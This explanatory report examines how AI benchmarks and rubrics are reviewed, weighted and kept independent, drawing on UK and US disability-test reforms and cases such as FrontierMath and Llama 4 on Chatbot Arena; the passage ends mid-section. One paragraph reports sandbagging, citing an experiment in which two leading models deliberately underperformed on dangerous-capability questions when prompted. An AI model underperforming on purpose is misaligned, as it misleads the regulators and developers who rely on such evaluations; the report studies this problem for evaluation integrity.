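# Independent revision of AI evaluation rubrics and benchmarks

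## What benchmarks and rubrics decide, and how their criteria come into dispute

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Most current benchmarks test language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to decide which methods work, and lawmakers have begun to attach legal duties to them. Some stored answers are wrong, some questions measure a different skill from the one in the benchmark's title, and experts disagree about how much each part of an answer should count. The companies whose systems are tested, or the organisation that runs the benchmark, often know it best. In an independent review, people whom neither controls revise the benchmark.

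Governments faced the same difficulty earlier with the tests that decide who receives disability benefits. The United Kingdom has two such tests, both points-based, and independent reviewers have examined them publicly since the early 2010s. AI evaluation has no comparable record yet, so the British one is worth studying closely.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or task with a stored correct answer, called the answer key. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for journalists and policymakers, describes the typical benchmark as two datasets, one of prompts and one of expected answers. In GSM8K, for example, a set of school maths problems, the model answers each word problem with a number, a program compares that number with the key, and the model's score is the share of matches. In programming tests, the key is usually a hidden program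 that runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

Matching a response to a stored answer does not work when many different answers are good, as with replies to a patient's question. Tests of this kind use a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria, each with a weight in points. The weight is positive for something a response should contain and negative for something it should not. A grader decides whether each criterion applies to the response. The grader may be a human expert or a model judge, which is an AI model that marks another model's responses.

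*PanCanBench* (2026) tests how well language models handle questions about pancreatic cancer. Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points, and the model judge awards all of the points or none wherever possible. This makes it easier for two graders to agree, but a response that covers most of a criterion gets the same zero as one that ignores it. Every criterion is a complete sentence, so that it makes sense on its own, and the designers check that the wording is clear by trying the criteria on several AI-written responses.

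The pass mark, the score at which a result triggers a decision, comes last. A benchmark does not need one if people use it only to compare systems. A regulator or developer (the company or group whose system is under test) may later add one for a decision the benchmark was not designed to inform.

### A small rubric, worked by hand

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes a question from someone whose neck hurts after too long bent over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, reproduces three of the criteria for it. A response earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 if it fails to recommend professional help should symptoms such as tingling or numbness develop. The scoring rule is a fraction:

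score = (sum of the weights of the criteria that apply) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

An invented rubric with smaller numbers shows how much each weight affects the score. For a question about how to treat a minor burn, it gives +5 for advice to cool the burn under running water, +3 for saying when to see a doctor, and −4 for recommending ice. The positive weights add up to 8. Answer A recommends only running water. Answer B recommends running water, explains when to see a doctor, and also suggests ice.

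| Weights (water, doctor, ice) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| +5, +3, −4 | 5/8 = 62.5% | (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 50% |
| +5, +6, −4 | 5/11 = 45.5% | (5 + 6 − 4)/11 = 63.6% |
| +5, +3, −2 | 5/8 = 62.5% | (5 + 3 − 2)/8 = 75% |

With a pass mark of 60%, A passes and B fails under the original weights. Doubling the weight of the advice about doctors makes A fail and B pass, although neither answer has changed and no factual error has been corrected. A's score falls because the new weight increases the divisor. A softer penalty raises B's score without changing A's, because the divisor excludes negative weights. Negative weights can also push a score below zero, so an answer that recommended only ice would score −4/8, or −50%.

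### When a score becomes a condition

A wrong benchmark score does more harm when a decision depends on it than when it only misleads readers of a league table. A developer can promise to hold back a model, or to add safeguards, if it scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. Legislators can write similar thresholds into law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU AI Act, under which benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk. When a benchmark is used this way, what matters about a score is whether it falls above or below the threshold.

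Chance alone can decide whether a model reaches a benchmark's pass mark. If a model would get 60% right over an unlimited supply of similar items, its score on a 200-item benchmark will fall between about 53% and 67% 19 times out of 20. A pass mark of 60% would therefore put some models in different legal or commercial categories even though the difference between their scores could be due to chance.

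A developer wants a high score on a league table, but it has a reason to want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities if a high one brings extra duties. Eriksson and colleagues treat deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a recognised problem. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities. Both did so while maintaining their performance on harmless questions.

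### Four kinds of dispute

Aspen Digital lists three ways a benchmark can fail: bad data, flawed measurement and misread results. People can also dispute how a rubric assigns points and where the pass mark is set. It helps to keep these four kinds of dispute separate because evidence that settles one often doesn't help settle another.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong, as when it lists as toxic a compound that chemists have shown to be harmless. Aspen Digital reports that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent benchmark, had wrong or unsupportable answers. Facts can settle a dispute over this kind of error. Where specialists disagree, the reviewer needs to show that no single answer is defensible, and then the item should be removed.

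A test item can have a correct answer key and still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues cite the case of a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% without the images that showed a drain. Experiments can expose such faults, as one did here, but only once people agree on what the test should measure. That is easier for a collapsed lung than for "fairness" or "harmlessness", which have rival definitions, and choosing one is partly a value judgement.

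People can also dispute a benchmark's weights and pass mark. In the HealthBench example, a response earns 6 points for advising more phone calls and loses 5 for omitting the warning signs of something serious. A doctor might well want those weights reversed. *GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench more generally for using weights that people chose without a clear rationale for ranking one element above another. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, so that readers can check the evidence behind each one. This is a real improvement, but while a guideline can show how sure doctors are that a treatment works, it does not determine how many points to deduct for an omission. Similarly, data can show how many unsafe systems would pass with a pass mark of 60% and how many safe ones would fail at 70%, but somebody still has to choose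 between those two errors.

A sound test can also be used for a purpose it wasn't built for, as when a company cites a model's bar exam result as proof of legal skill. Eriksson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who objected that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. According to Aspen Digital, many leading models for diagnosing skin disease scored highly on a standard image collection, but when researchers then used a benchmark that reports results by skin tone, they found that popular models did much worse on darker skin. Evidence can show how well a score predicts performance in the new setting, but how good the prediction must be before a hospital may rely on it is a matter of judgment.

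Reviewers make a mistake when they treat a choice as a correction. For example, if a panel raises a criterion's weight from 3 to 6 and lists the change as an error it fixed, outsiders can't tell that the panel made a choice, so they can't challenge it.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Psychologists have a name for the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure: construct validity. A construct is a quality, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two classic checks. Several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should broadly agree about which models are good at it (convergent validity), and their scores should follow one another more closely than they follow scores for unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).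 The simplest mathematical form of the idea is a latent factor model, which in its basic version reads:

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = λ*ⱼ* × θ*ᵢ* + error

Here θ is the model's hidden ability and λ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it. If λ is close to zero, the scores depend mostly on something else. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, since two maths benchmarks may agree because both reward memorised answers. The discriminant check has already exposed a problem in AI safety. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that many widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

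*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025), the largest survey of the subject, began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out articles that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers then read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its authors said they were measuring, which tasks they chose, how they scored the responses and what they claimed based on the results.

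Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks rest on a widely agreed definition. For convenience, 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, to show why this is a problem. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

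Scoring was mostly mechanical. Exact matching played some part in 81.3% of the benchmarks and model judges in 17.1%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for pass marks because, for most benchmarks, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point gap is meaningful. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure.

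These counts describe what authors wrote down, which is only a proxy for how good their tests are, since a benchmark without a stated definition may still measure something useful. The coding was also fairly rough. Most articles had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and those may well include some that matter for release decisions. Still, the shortage of statistical testing is too large for any plausible amount of miscoding to remove.

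Bean and colleagues also applied their checklist to GSM8K. They judge the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths questions, but are more doubtful when people read its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. Validity therefore depends on the claim as much as on the items. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, a likely sign of contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in the training data.

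### Why flawed tests stay in use

Few people gain from finding such faults. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collected the reasons from about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, and many benchmarks began inside the industry, around tasks with commercial value. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Academics can publish a paper about a new model or a record score, but they get much less credit for careful work on the test itself.

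Established benchmarks then stay in use out of habit. A benchmark may become standard because it was released alongside a model that became popular, and reviewers then expect every new paper to report a score on it. Outsiders often lack the means to check the results. One team examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing their results. Developers also tune their systems to the test, which leads to the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

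Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers and followed the citations in both directions. This method shows the range of complaints but not how common each fault is, so the counts in Bean and colleagues are a better guide to frequency. The review is still valuable for its discussion of incentives, which explains why the faults do not correct themselves. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that regulators should not treat citation counts as a sign of quality and need standard methods for deciding which benchmarks to trust.

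### Two disability tests built like rubrics

The Work Capability Assessment (WCA), in use since 2008, decides whether illness or disability limits a person's capability for work. *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013, Schedule 6* (2013) set out 17 activities, each with a list of descriptors, or statements of what a person can or cannot do, worth 0, 6, 9 or 15 points. *Limited capability for work*, the regulation that fixes the pass mark, requires 15 points in total and counts only the highest-scoring descriptor in each activity. Someone who cannot cover more than 100 metres without stopping because of exhaustion gets 9 points, and another 6 if they cannot raise either arm above head height, which brings them to 15. If the same person could manage 150 metres, the 9 points would drop to 6, and their total of 12 would be too low.

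Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability, whether or not the person works. The test for it is also called PIP. About 4 million people were entitled to the benefit in April 2026, according to the interim report of the Timms Review, a government-commissioned review of PIP. The test has a daily living part and a mobility part, and according to *ADM Chapter P2*, the official guidance for people who decide claims, 8 points in either part bring the standard rate for that part and 12 bring the enhanced rate. A person counts as able to do something only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. The guidance gives the example of Louise, who can walk 100 metres but for several hours afterwards can take only a few steps at a time without severe pain. She belongs in the band for people who can move between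 1 and 20 metres, which is worth 12 points.

| Part of an AI rubric | WCA | PIP |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Activity, such as reaching | Activity, such as preparing food |
| Criterion | Descriptor | Descriptor |
| Weight | 0, 6, 9 or 15 points | Points for each descriptor |
| Grader | Health professional advises, official decides | Health professional advises, official decides |
| Total score | Sum over all activities | Separate sums for daily living and mobility |
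| Pass mark | 15 | 8 (standard rate) or 12 (enhanced rate) |

The match is imperfect because neither test has negative weights or divides by the points available. Neither has an answer key either, since there is no record of the true answer to whether a given person can work. Disputes about the WCA and PIP therefore concern what the descriptors capture and where the thresholds are set. The Timms Review's interim report records doubts about whether PIP's descriptors reflect the lives of people whose conditions fluctuate or are hard to see, which is a complaint about construct validity. Its co-chairs also expected to face "questions that cannot be answered by data alone". In a March 2026 debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Work Capability Assessment Timescales Debate* (2026) reproduces, a minister criticised the WCA's division of people into those who can work and those who cannot, and confirmed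 that the government plans to abolish the test.

Both points systems remain in force for now. The Timms Review's final report, published on 24 November 2026, called for rebalancing PIP's criteria and, as LBC's *Process for claiming disability benefit is too 'complex' and 'dehumanising'* reports, for independent advice and scrutiny of any new ones. The government has so far accepted two recommendations: a fast track for people with severe, well-evidenced conditions and fewer repeat reviews for those whose needs will not lessen. According to FE News' *Timms Review Deep Dive*, the government's plans for the rest are expected in a White Paper in the new year.

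## Deciding when a review is due

A review can start in three ways. It can follow a fixed schedule, such as every year or every five years, whatever condition the test is in. It can start when a measured statistic crosses a threshold, for instance when the five best models all score above 95%. Or the criteria can expire on a set date unless somebody renews them.

### Fixed dates

Reviews on a fixed schedule are hard to evade because nobody has to agree that something is wrong before one begins. UK law required a review of the Work Capability Assessment (WCA) in each of its first five years. The drawback is that reviewers do the work even when little has changed, and the main difficulty is choosing the interval.

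The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs federal disability benefits, had evidence to help it decide how often to update its data on what jobs demand of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects these data through a national survey. According to the SSA's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*, the bureau's research showed that an update every five to ten years is enough to keep up with changes in jobs. The bureau collected its second wave of data over five years and has since extended the third to eight, at the SSA's request, to save money. Eight years is still within the range, but the change shows how easily the body that pays for a review can postpone it.

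Language models change much faster than jobs do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models overtook people within 18 months of its release. A review every two years would have come too late.

### Seven reasons to stop using a benchmark

A trigger avoids needless reviews, but somebody has to keep measuring, and that person can delay a review by choosing a lenient statistic. A trigger also misses any fault that doesn't affect the scores. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose seven criteria for deprecation, which means formally telling people to stop using all or part of a benchmark. They set no thresholds and want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents building up over time. The table pairs each criterion with something a reviewer could measure and the judgement the reviewer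 would still have to make.

| Criterion | What a reviewer could measure | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Whether gaps between top scores are larger than chance | How fine a distinction the test's users need |
| Contamination | Copies of items in training data; the drop in scores on new items of the same kind | How large a drop to accept |
| Statistical bias | The score of a system that always gives the commonest answer | Whether the imbalance matches real use |
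| Annotation errors | The share of wrong answer keys in a checked sample | How many errors are too many, and how serious each one is |
| Task obsolescence | How often people still need the task done | Whether the skill still matters |
| Invalidated assumptions | How well scores predict results on more realistic tasks | Which simplifications are acceptable |
| Semantic drift | Whether new annotators give old items the same labels | Whose use of a word should count |

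Saturation looks like the easiest trigger to turn into a number, but the right threshold depends on how accurate the answer key is. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A model that answered every question correctly might therefore score only about 94%, and a trigger set at 97% might never go off.

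The same audit shows why a benchmark's average rate of annotation errors is a poor trigger for review. In MMLU's virology section, 57% of the questions checked had errors. A rule that required a review when a tenth of all items were wrong would not have led to a review of that section.

Contamination and statistical bias can also be measured. Suppose 95 of the 100 items in an anomaly-detection test are normal. A system that labels everything normal scores 95% without finding any anomalies. San Joaquin and colleagues think partial deprecation may be enough for both faults, since the operator can remove leaked items or rebalance the sample.

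A benchmark can be free of all these faults and still be out of date. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, gives unscrambling letters into words as much weight as causal reasoning, though unscrambling may no longer reveal much about models built to reason. The "needle in a haystack" test, which asks a model to find one fact planted in a long text, is based on the assumption that this resembles real use. But in real use, a model often has to gather several facts and reason about them. San Joaquin and colleagues say that obsolete tasks and failed assumptions usually call for full deprecation.

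Semantic drift is slower. If annotators labelled a set of comments as offensive ten years ago, a new group could relabel a sample, and the rate of disagreement would show how far usage had moved, though not which group was right. Because several of the seven criteria depend on judgement in this way, San Joaquin and colleagues recommend regular assessments in which someone tracks scores, reads the published criticism and asks users for their views. In practice, triggers therefore need to be backed by scheduled reviews.

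### How fast a test wears out

Esposito and Zhang describe the wear on a benchmark with an equation:

B(t+1) = (1 − δ)B(t) + A

B is validity, which here means how well the items still separate the strongest models. This is narrower than construct validity. δ is the share of B lost in each period, and A is the amount renewal restores. Validity falls faster as models improve and as developers see the items or train models to do well on them. Renewal depends on money, access to expert question writers and how accountable the benchmark's operator is.

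In an invented example, a benchmark starts with a validity (B) of 0.9 and loses 30% of it each period (δ = 0.3). Without renewal, validity falls to 0.63 after one period and 0.44 after two. Random error in the scores is proportional to 1/B in the model, so it has roughly doubled by then. If renewal adds 0.15 each period (A = 0.15), validity falls to 0.78, then to about 0.70, and eventually settles at A ÷ δ = 0.5, where the loss (0.3 × 0.5) equals the renewal. Holding validity at 0.8 would take renewal of 0.24 a period. If losses rose to 50%, renewal of 0.15 would hold validity at only 0.3.

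The starting value drops out of that formula, so a careful launch delays where the benchmark ends up but doesn't change it. Renewal also becomes more expensive as models improve. An item separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, and fewer people can write such items as that limit rises. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of each new item rises at an increasing rate.

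Esposito and Zhang have not fitted their theoretical model to the history of any benchmark, so there is not yet an estimate of δ that could be used to set a review date. In their pay data from a platform where more than 1,000 professionals carry out AI training and evaluation tasks, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. This supports the assumption about cost but does not show how fast benchmarks decay.

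### Scoring benchmarks for durability

Without a measured decay rate, a reviewer can at least check what a benchmark's operator has done to slow the decay. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a scoring system for this, called BenchRisk, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. They estimated the severity of each failure on a scale from 0 to 1 and set its starting likelihood at 1. Precautions reduce severity, likelihood or both, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes.

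One of the failures, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the test as often as they like. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts on-demand testing, and BenchRisk counts this as cutting the failure's likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate gains 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a common-sense test that anyone can run, gains no points.

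McGregor and colleagues convert the points into scores from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, including longevity. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28. Half of the 26 benchmarks, including GSM8K, scored 5 or less, and six scored zero. The public version of ARC-AGI scored only 9, so secrecy probably accounts for much of the difference between the two versions. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to the aims of academic authors, who are expected to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

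These scores measure precautions, and it is less certain that the precautions make a benchmark last. Among seven of the benchmarks, the team found that models had improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI, but they say that seven is far too few to draw conclusions from. When five of them scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The gap between 75 and 5 is too wide for rater disagreement to explain, but small differences between benchmarks mean little. BenchRisk also shares an author with AILuminate, the top scorer. A reviewer could reasonably look at a benchmark sooner if its longevity score is low.

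### Replacing prompts as they wear out

MLCommons expects even AILuminate to degrade, and in April 2026 it described a system for continuously replacing the benchmark's prompts. AILuminate has 24,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories, with more in reserve. MLCommons will replace prompts based on their measured performance rather than on a fixed schedule. A prompt may be due for replacement if nearly every model passes it or if its results merely duplicate those of other prompts. The measurements draw on item response theory, a statistical method from school and professional exams that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones.

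Replacing prompts one at a time could slowly turn the benchmark into a different test. To prevent this, the system recalculates the balance of hazards, difficulty and language after every change and orders new prompts to fill any gaps. When the model judge can't mark a response with confidence, the response goes to a human reviewer. MLCommons argues that prompts whose responses are hard to mark often test the most important boundaries, so dropping them would remove some of the most useful prompts.

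This is the most complete trigger described here, and the most demanding. It needs a steady supply of trained contributors, and agreements with AI companies so that their abuse filters don't block thousands of harmful-looking prompts. MLCommons was still building the first parts during 2026, so there are no results on whether the system keeps scores comparable while the prompts change. The operator also still measures its own test.

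### Criteria that expire

The Social Security Administration has put expiry dates on its medical listings for decades. The listings describe, by body system, the impairments severe enough to qualify an adult for disability benefits regardless of age, education or work history. About half of successful claims in 2022 were decided this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025). Under an early rule, first proposed in 1991, the criteria would expire after four years unless the government extended them or revised and reissued them.

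The Social Security Administration now routinely extends the expiry dates of its listings. NOSSCR, an association of people who represent claimants, reports that the agency moved the date for its sight, hearing and speech listings to 2020 when it extended them in 2018, and extended them again in 2020 and 2022. The agency's *Extension of Expiration Dates for 13 Body System Listings* (2025) then moved that date to June 2031 and gave 12 other sets of listings about five more years. Because the agency changed only the dates, it did not ask for public comment.

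The agency had little choice about extending the 13 sets of criteria. If they had lapsed, officials would have had no criteria for those conditions at a stage that settles a large share of claims. An expiry date is meant to pressure an agency into reviewing its criteria, but letting these expire would have hurt claimants more than the agency.

The Social Security Administration renewed its heart listings for 20 years without fully revising them. According to its proposal for new listings, it last revised them fully in January 2006 and first asked for comments on another revision in April 2008. The final rule came out on 2 July 2026 and took effect on 30 October, as the Empire Justice Center's *Revisions to Cardiovascular Listings* (2026) reports. It gives cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, its own listing for the first time. Over those 20 years, people with the condition had to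 fit their claims under more general headings.

An expiry date is a better tool when people can manage without the test for a while. Researchers can turn to another league-table benchmark if one lapses, but legal duties triggered by a test may lapse with it, so the law would have to name a fallback in advance. Renewal could also be made harder, for example by requiring the operator to publish evidence that the criteria still work.

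### A job list from 1991

When the medical listings don't settle a claim, the SSA asks whether the person could do their old job or some other work. Its main source for this is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes more than 12,000 occupations. The Department of Labor last updated the dictionary in 1991, and it has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service found that, among claims decided in 2022, 35.8% of refusals in the insurance programme and 44.2% of adult refusals in the means-tested one were made because the SSA judged that the person could adjust to other work.

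A person can therefore lose a claim because of a job that hardly exists any more. In 2024 the agency stopped using 114 such occupations, including telegrapher, to deny claims. Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025) adds that the dictionary lacks the technology jobs created since the 1990s. It also lacks detailed information on the mental demands of work, which matters for claims based on mental illness.

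Nobody disputes that the dictionary is out of date, and the survey meant to replace it has been producing data for years. The SSA committed more than $300 million to the project between 2012 and 2024 and once expected to switch in 2020. But it put the change into a larger rule that would also have altered how age counts in a claim. Critics warned that hundreds of thousands of people could lose their benefits as a result, and in November 2025 the government dropped the whole rule. Michelle Spadafore, a lawyer for claimants in New York, told the outlet that stopping the rule was worth the delay to the job data. A month later, the Congressional Research Service reported that the agency had still not started using the new system.

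The factual update failed because it was tied to a contested choice. Separating the two would have helped, though perhaps not completely, because the new survey sorts work into fewer than 900 broad occupations, which the SSA concluded it couldn't use without larger changes to its rules. The episode also shows that collecting data on a schedule doesn't ensure that it gets used. The bureau kept collecting data in regular waves, but the SSA had no deadline for acting on it.

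### The case against frequent revision

Each revision interrupts the trend in results. San Joaquin and colleagues mention this mainly as a reason companies resist change, since a new test can disrupt leaderboards and undercut old claims. A regulator with no commercial stake also has this problem if it wants to know whether models have become safer since 2024, because it needs comparable results from then and now.

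Revision also changes the requirements for people who have prepared for the old test. The SSA allowed almost four months for training and new computer systems before its revised heart criteria took effect, but it applies the criteria to claims already pending. The Empire Justice Center, which advises claimants' representatives, warns that medical records that met the old wording may not meet the new wording. An AI developer that has spent months preparing for a legal test could make a similar complaint.

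An unbroken series of scores is worth little once the items have leaked, because a rising line may show only that models have memorised them. Running the old and new versions side by side for a time can preserve much of the comparison. Whether a revision is fair to developers depends on what changes. They have a fair claim to know the criteria, weights and pass mark well in advance, but not the individual items, which have to stay secret and fresh so that developers can't train to the test. An operator can therefore replace items as often as the measurements require, while changing the criteria rarely and with notice.

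The objection about cost is harder to answer, because MLCommons's system needs permanent staff and most academic benchmarks have none once the paper is out. Their authors can still withdraw the worst items, as the SSA did with 114 jobs, and this takes far less work than building a replacement. Even if they can't do that, an expiry date set at launch would let users know when to stop relying on the scores.

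## Keeping reviewers independent of the developers they test

The companies with the most at stake in a review are often the ones offering money, data and help to carry it out. A developer can influence a test in at least seven ways. Most are legal, and several start as a favour to a test operator that is short of funds.

| Channel | How it can change a result |
|---|---|
| Paying for the test | The operator may avoid findings that could cost it the next contract |
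| Owning the items | The developer decides who else may see or use them |
| Seeing items or answers early | The developer can train on them, or use them to choose between versions of a model |
| Choosing which version is scored | The score may belong to a model the public can't use, or to the best of many attempts |
| Sitting on the body that sets the rules | The developer can favour topics and weights that suit its own models |
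| Controlling access to the model | The developer can delay, limit or end the testing |
| Hiring the evaluators | People who hope to work for the developer have a reason to go easy on it |

Influence over the rules can be hard to spot because it doesn't require a single wrong answer. Esposito and Zhang add an equation for it to their model of benchmark decay:

new weight of an item = original weight + (λ × effort × fit)

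Effort is what a company spends on influencing the design, fit is whether the item suits its models, and λ is how easily the design process can be influenced. Suppose model A scores 80% on coding and 60% on law, while model B scores 60% on coding and 80% on law. With equal weights, both get 70%. If coding counts for 60% of the total, A gets 72% and B gets 68%. Dropping some of the law questions would have a similar effect, and Esposito and Zhang suspect that companies' influence usually takes this form. In their model, companies gain more from influencing the design as the stakes rise, so a benchmark that triggers legal duties needs more protection than one that only ranks models. They do not estimate λ for any real benchmark.

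### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that each typically take a specialist several hours. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25%.

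On the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper on the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, a contractor on the project complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements and had instructions not to email the problems or put them on shared editing sites. Many of them did not know that an AI company would receive the problems and solutions directly.

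Epoch AI then set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

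Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but got permission only in time for the launch of o3. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until the complaints in January.

OpenAI's terms explain only part of the secrecy, because the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied to the LessWrong post that Epoch AI had told some contributors about the funding, but not systematically and without naming the company. He apologised and wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

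Besiroglu also wrote that the held-out set, which OpenAI had not seen, made independent checks possible. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing that set and had not yet verified the 25% score. The mathematician personally believed the score was genuine, but no outsider had checked it when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and one contributor asked how anybody could check even a written promise. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many small experimental models on it and keeping whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and there is no public evidence that it did, but the arrangement left outsiders with only the company's word.

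When Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent explanations for gaps between the two organizations' scores. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or run a different subset of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). The gap shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test, but given these possible explanations, it is not evidence of cheating.

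Epoch AI now discloses the relationship wherever it presents the benchmark. The current version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, followed an audit that found errors in 42% of the problems. Its page states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The disclosure lets readers discount OpenAI's scores if they wish, but it does not change what OpenAI owns or can see.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

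On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The operator later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena.

In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models, to the LMArena leaderboard. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the version Meta had released to the public lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

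Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge for themselves, and promised to update its rules.

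Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the launch. The study covered 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best result.

Picking the best of many scores inflates a rating even when the variants are equally good. If 27 equally good variants are rated with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes some of the paper's larger figures. It puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and says that the inflation shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This is true of random error if new votes keep counting toward the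 published rating. But if the variants do differ, the developer also learns which style Arena's voters prefer, and new votes will not remove that advantage.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a model. The experiment shows that such data can help a model on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the data would raise a rating from human voters.

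Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and LMArena replies that Cohere had nine private tests in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the paper's calculations, but LMArena does not deny that private testing took place. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

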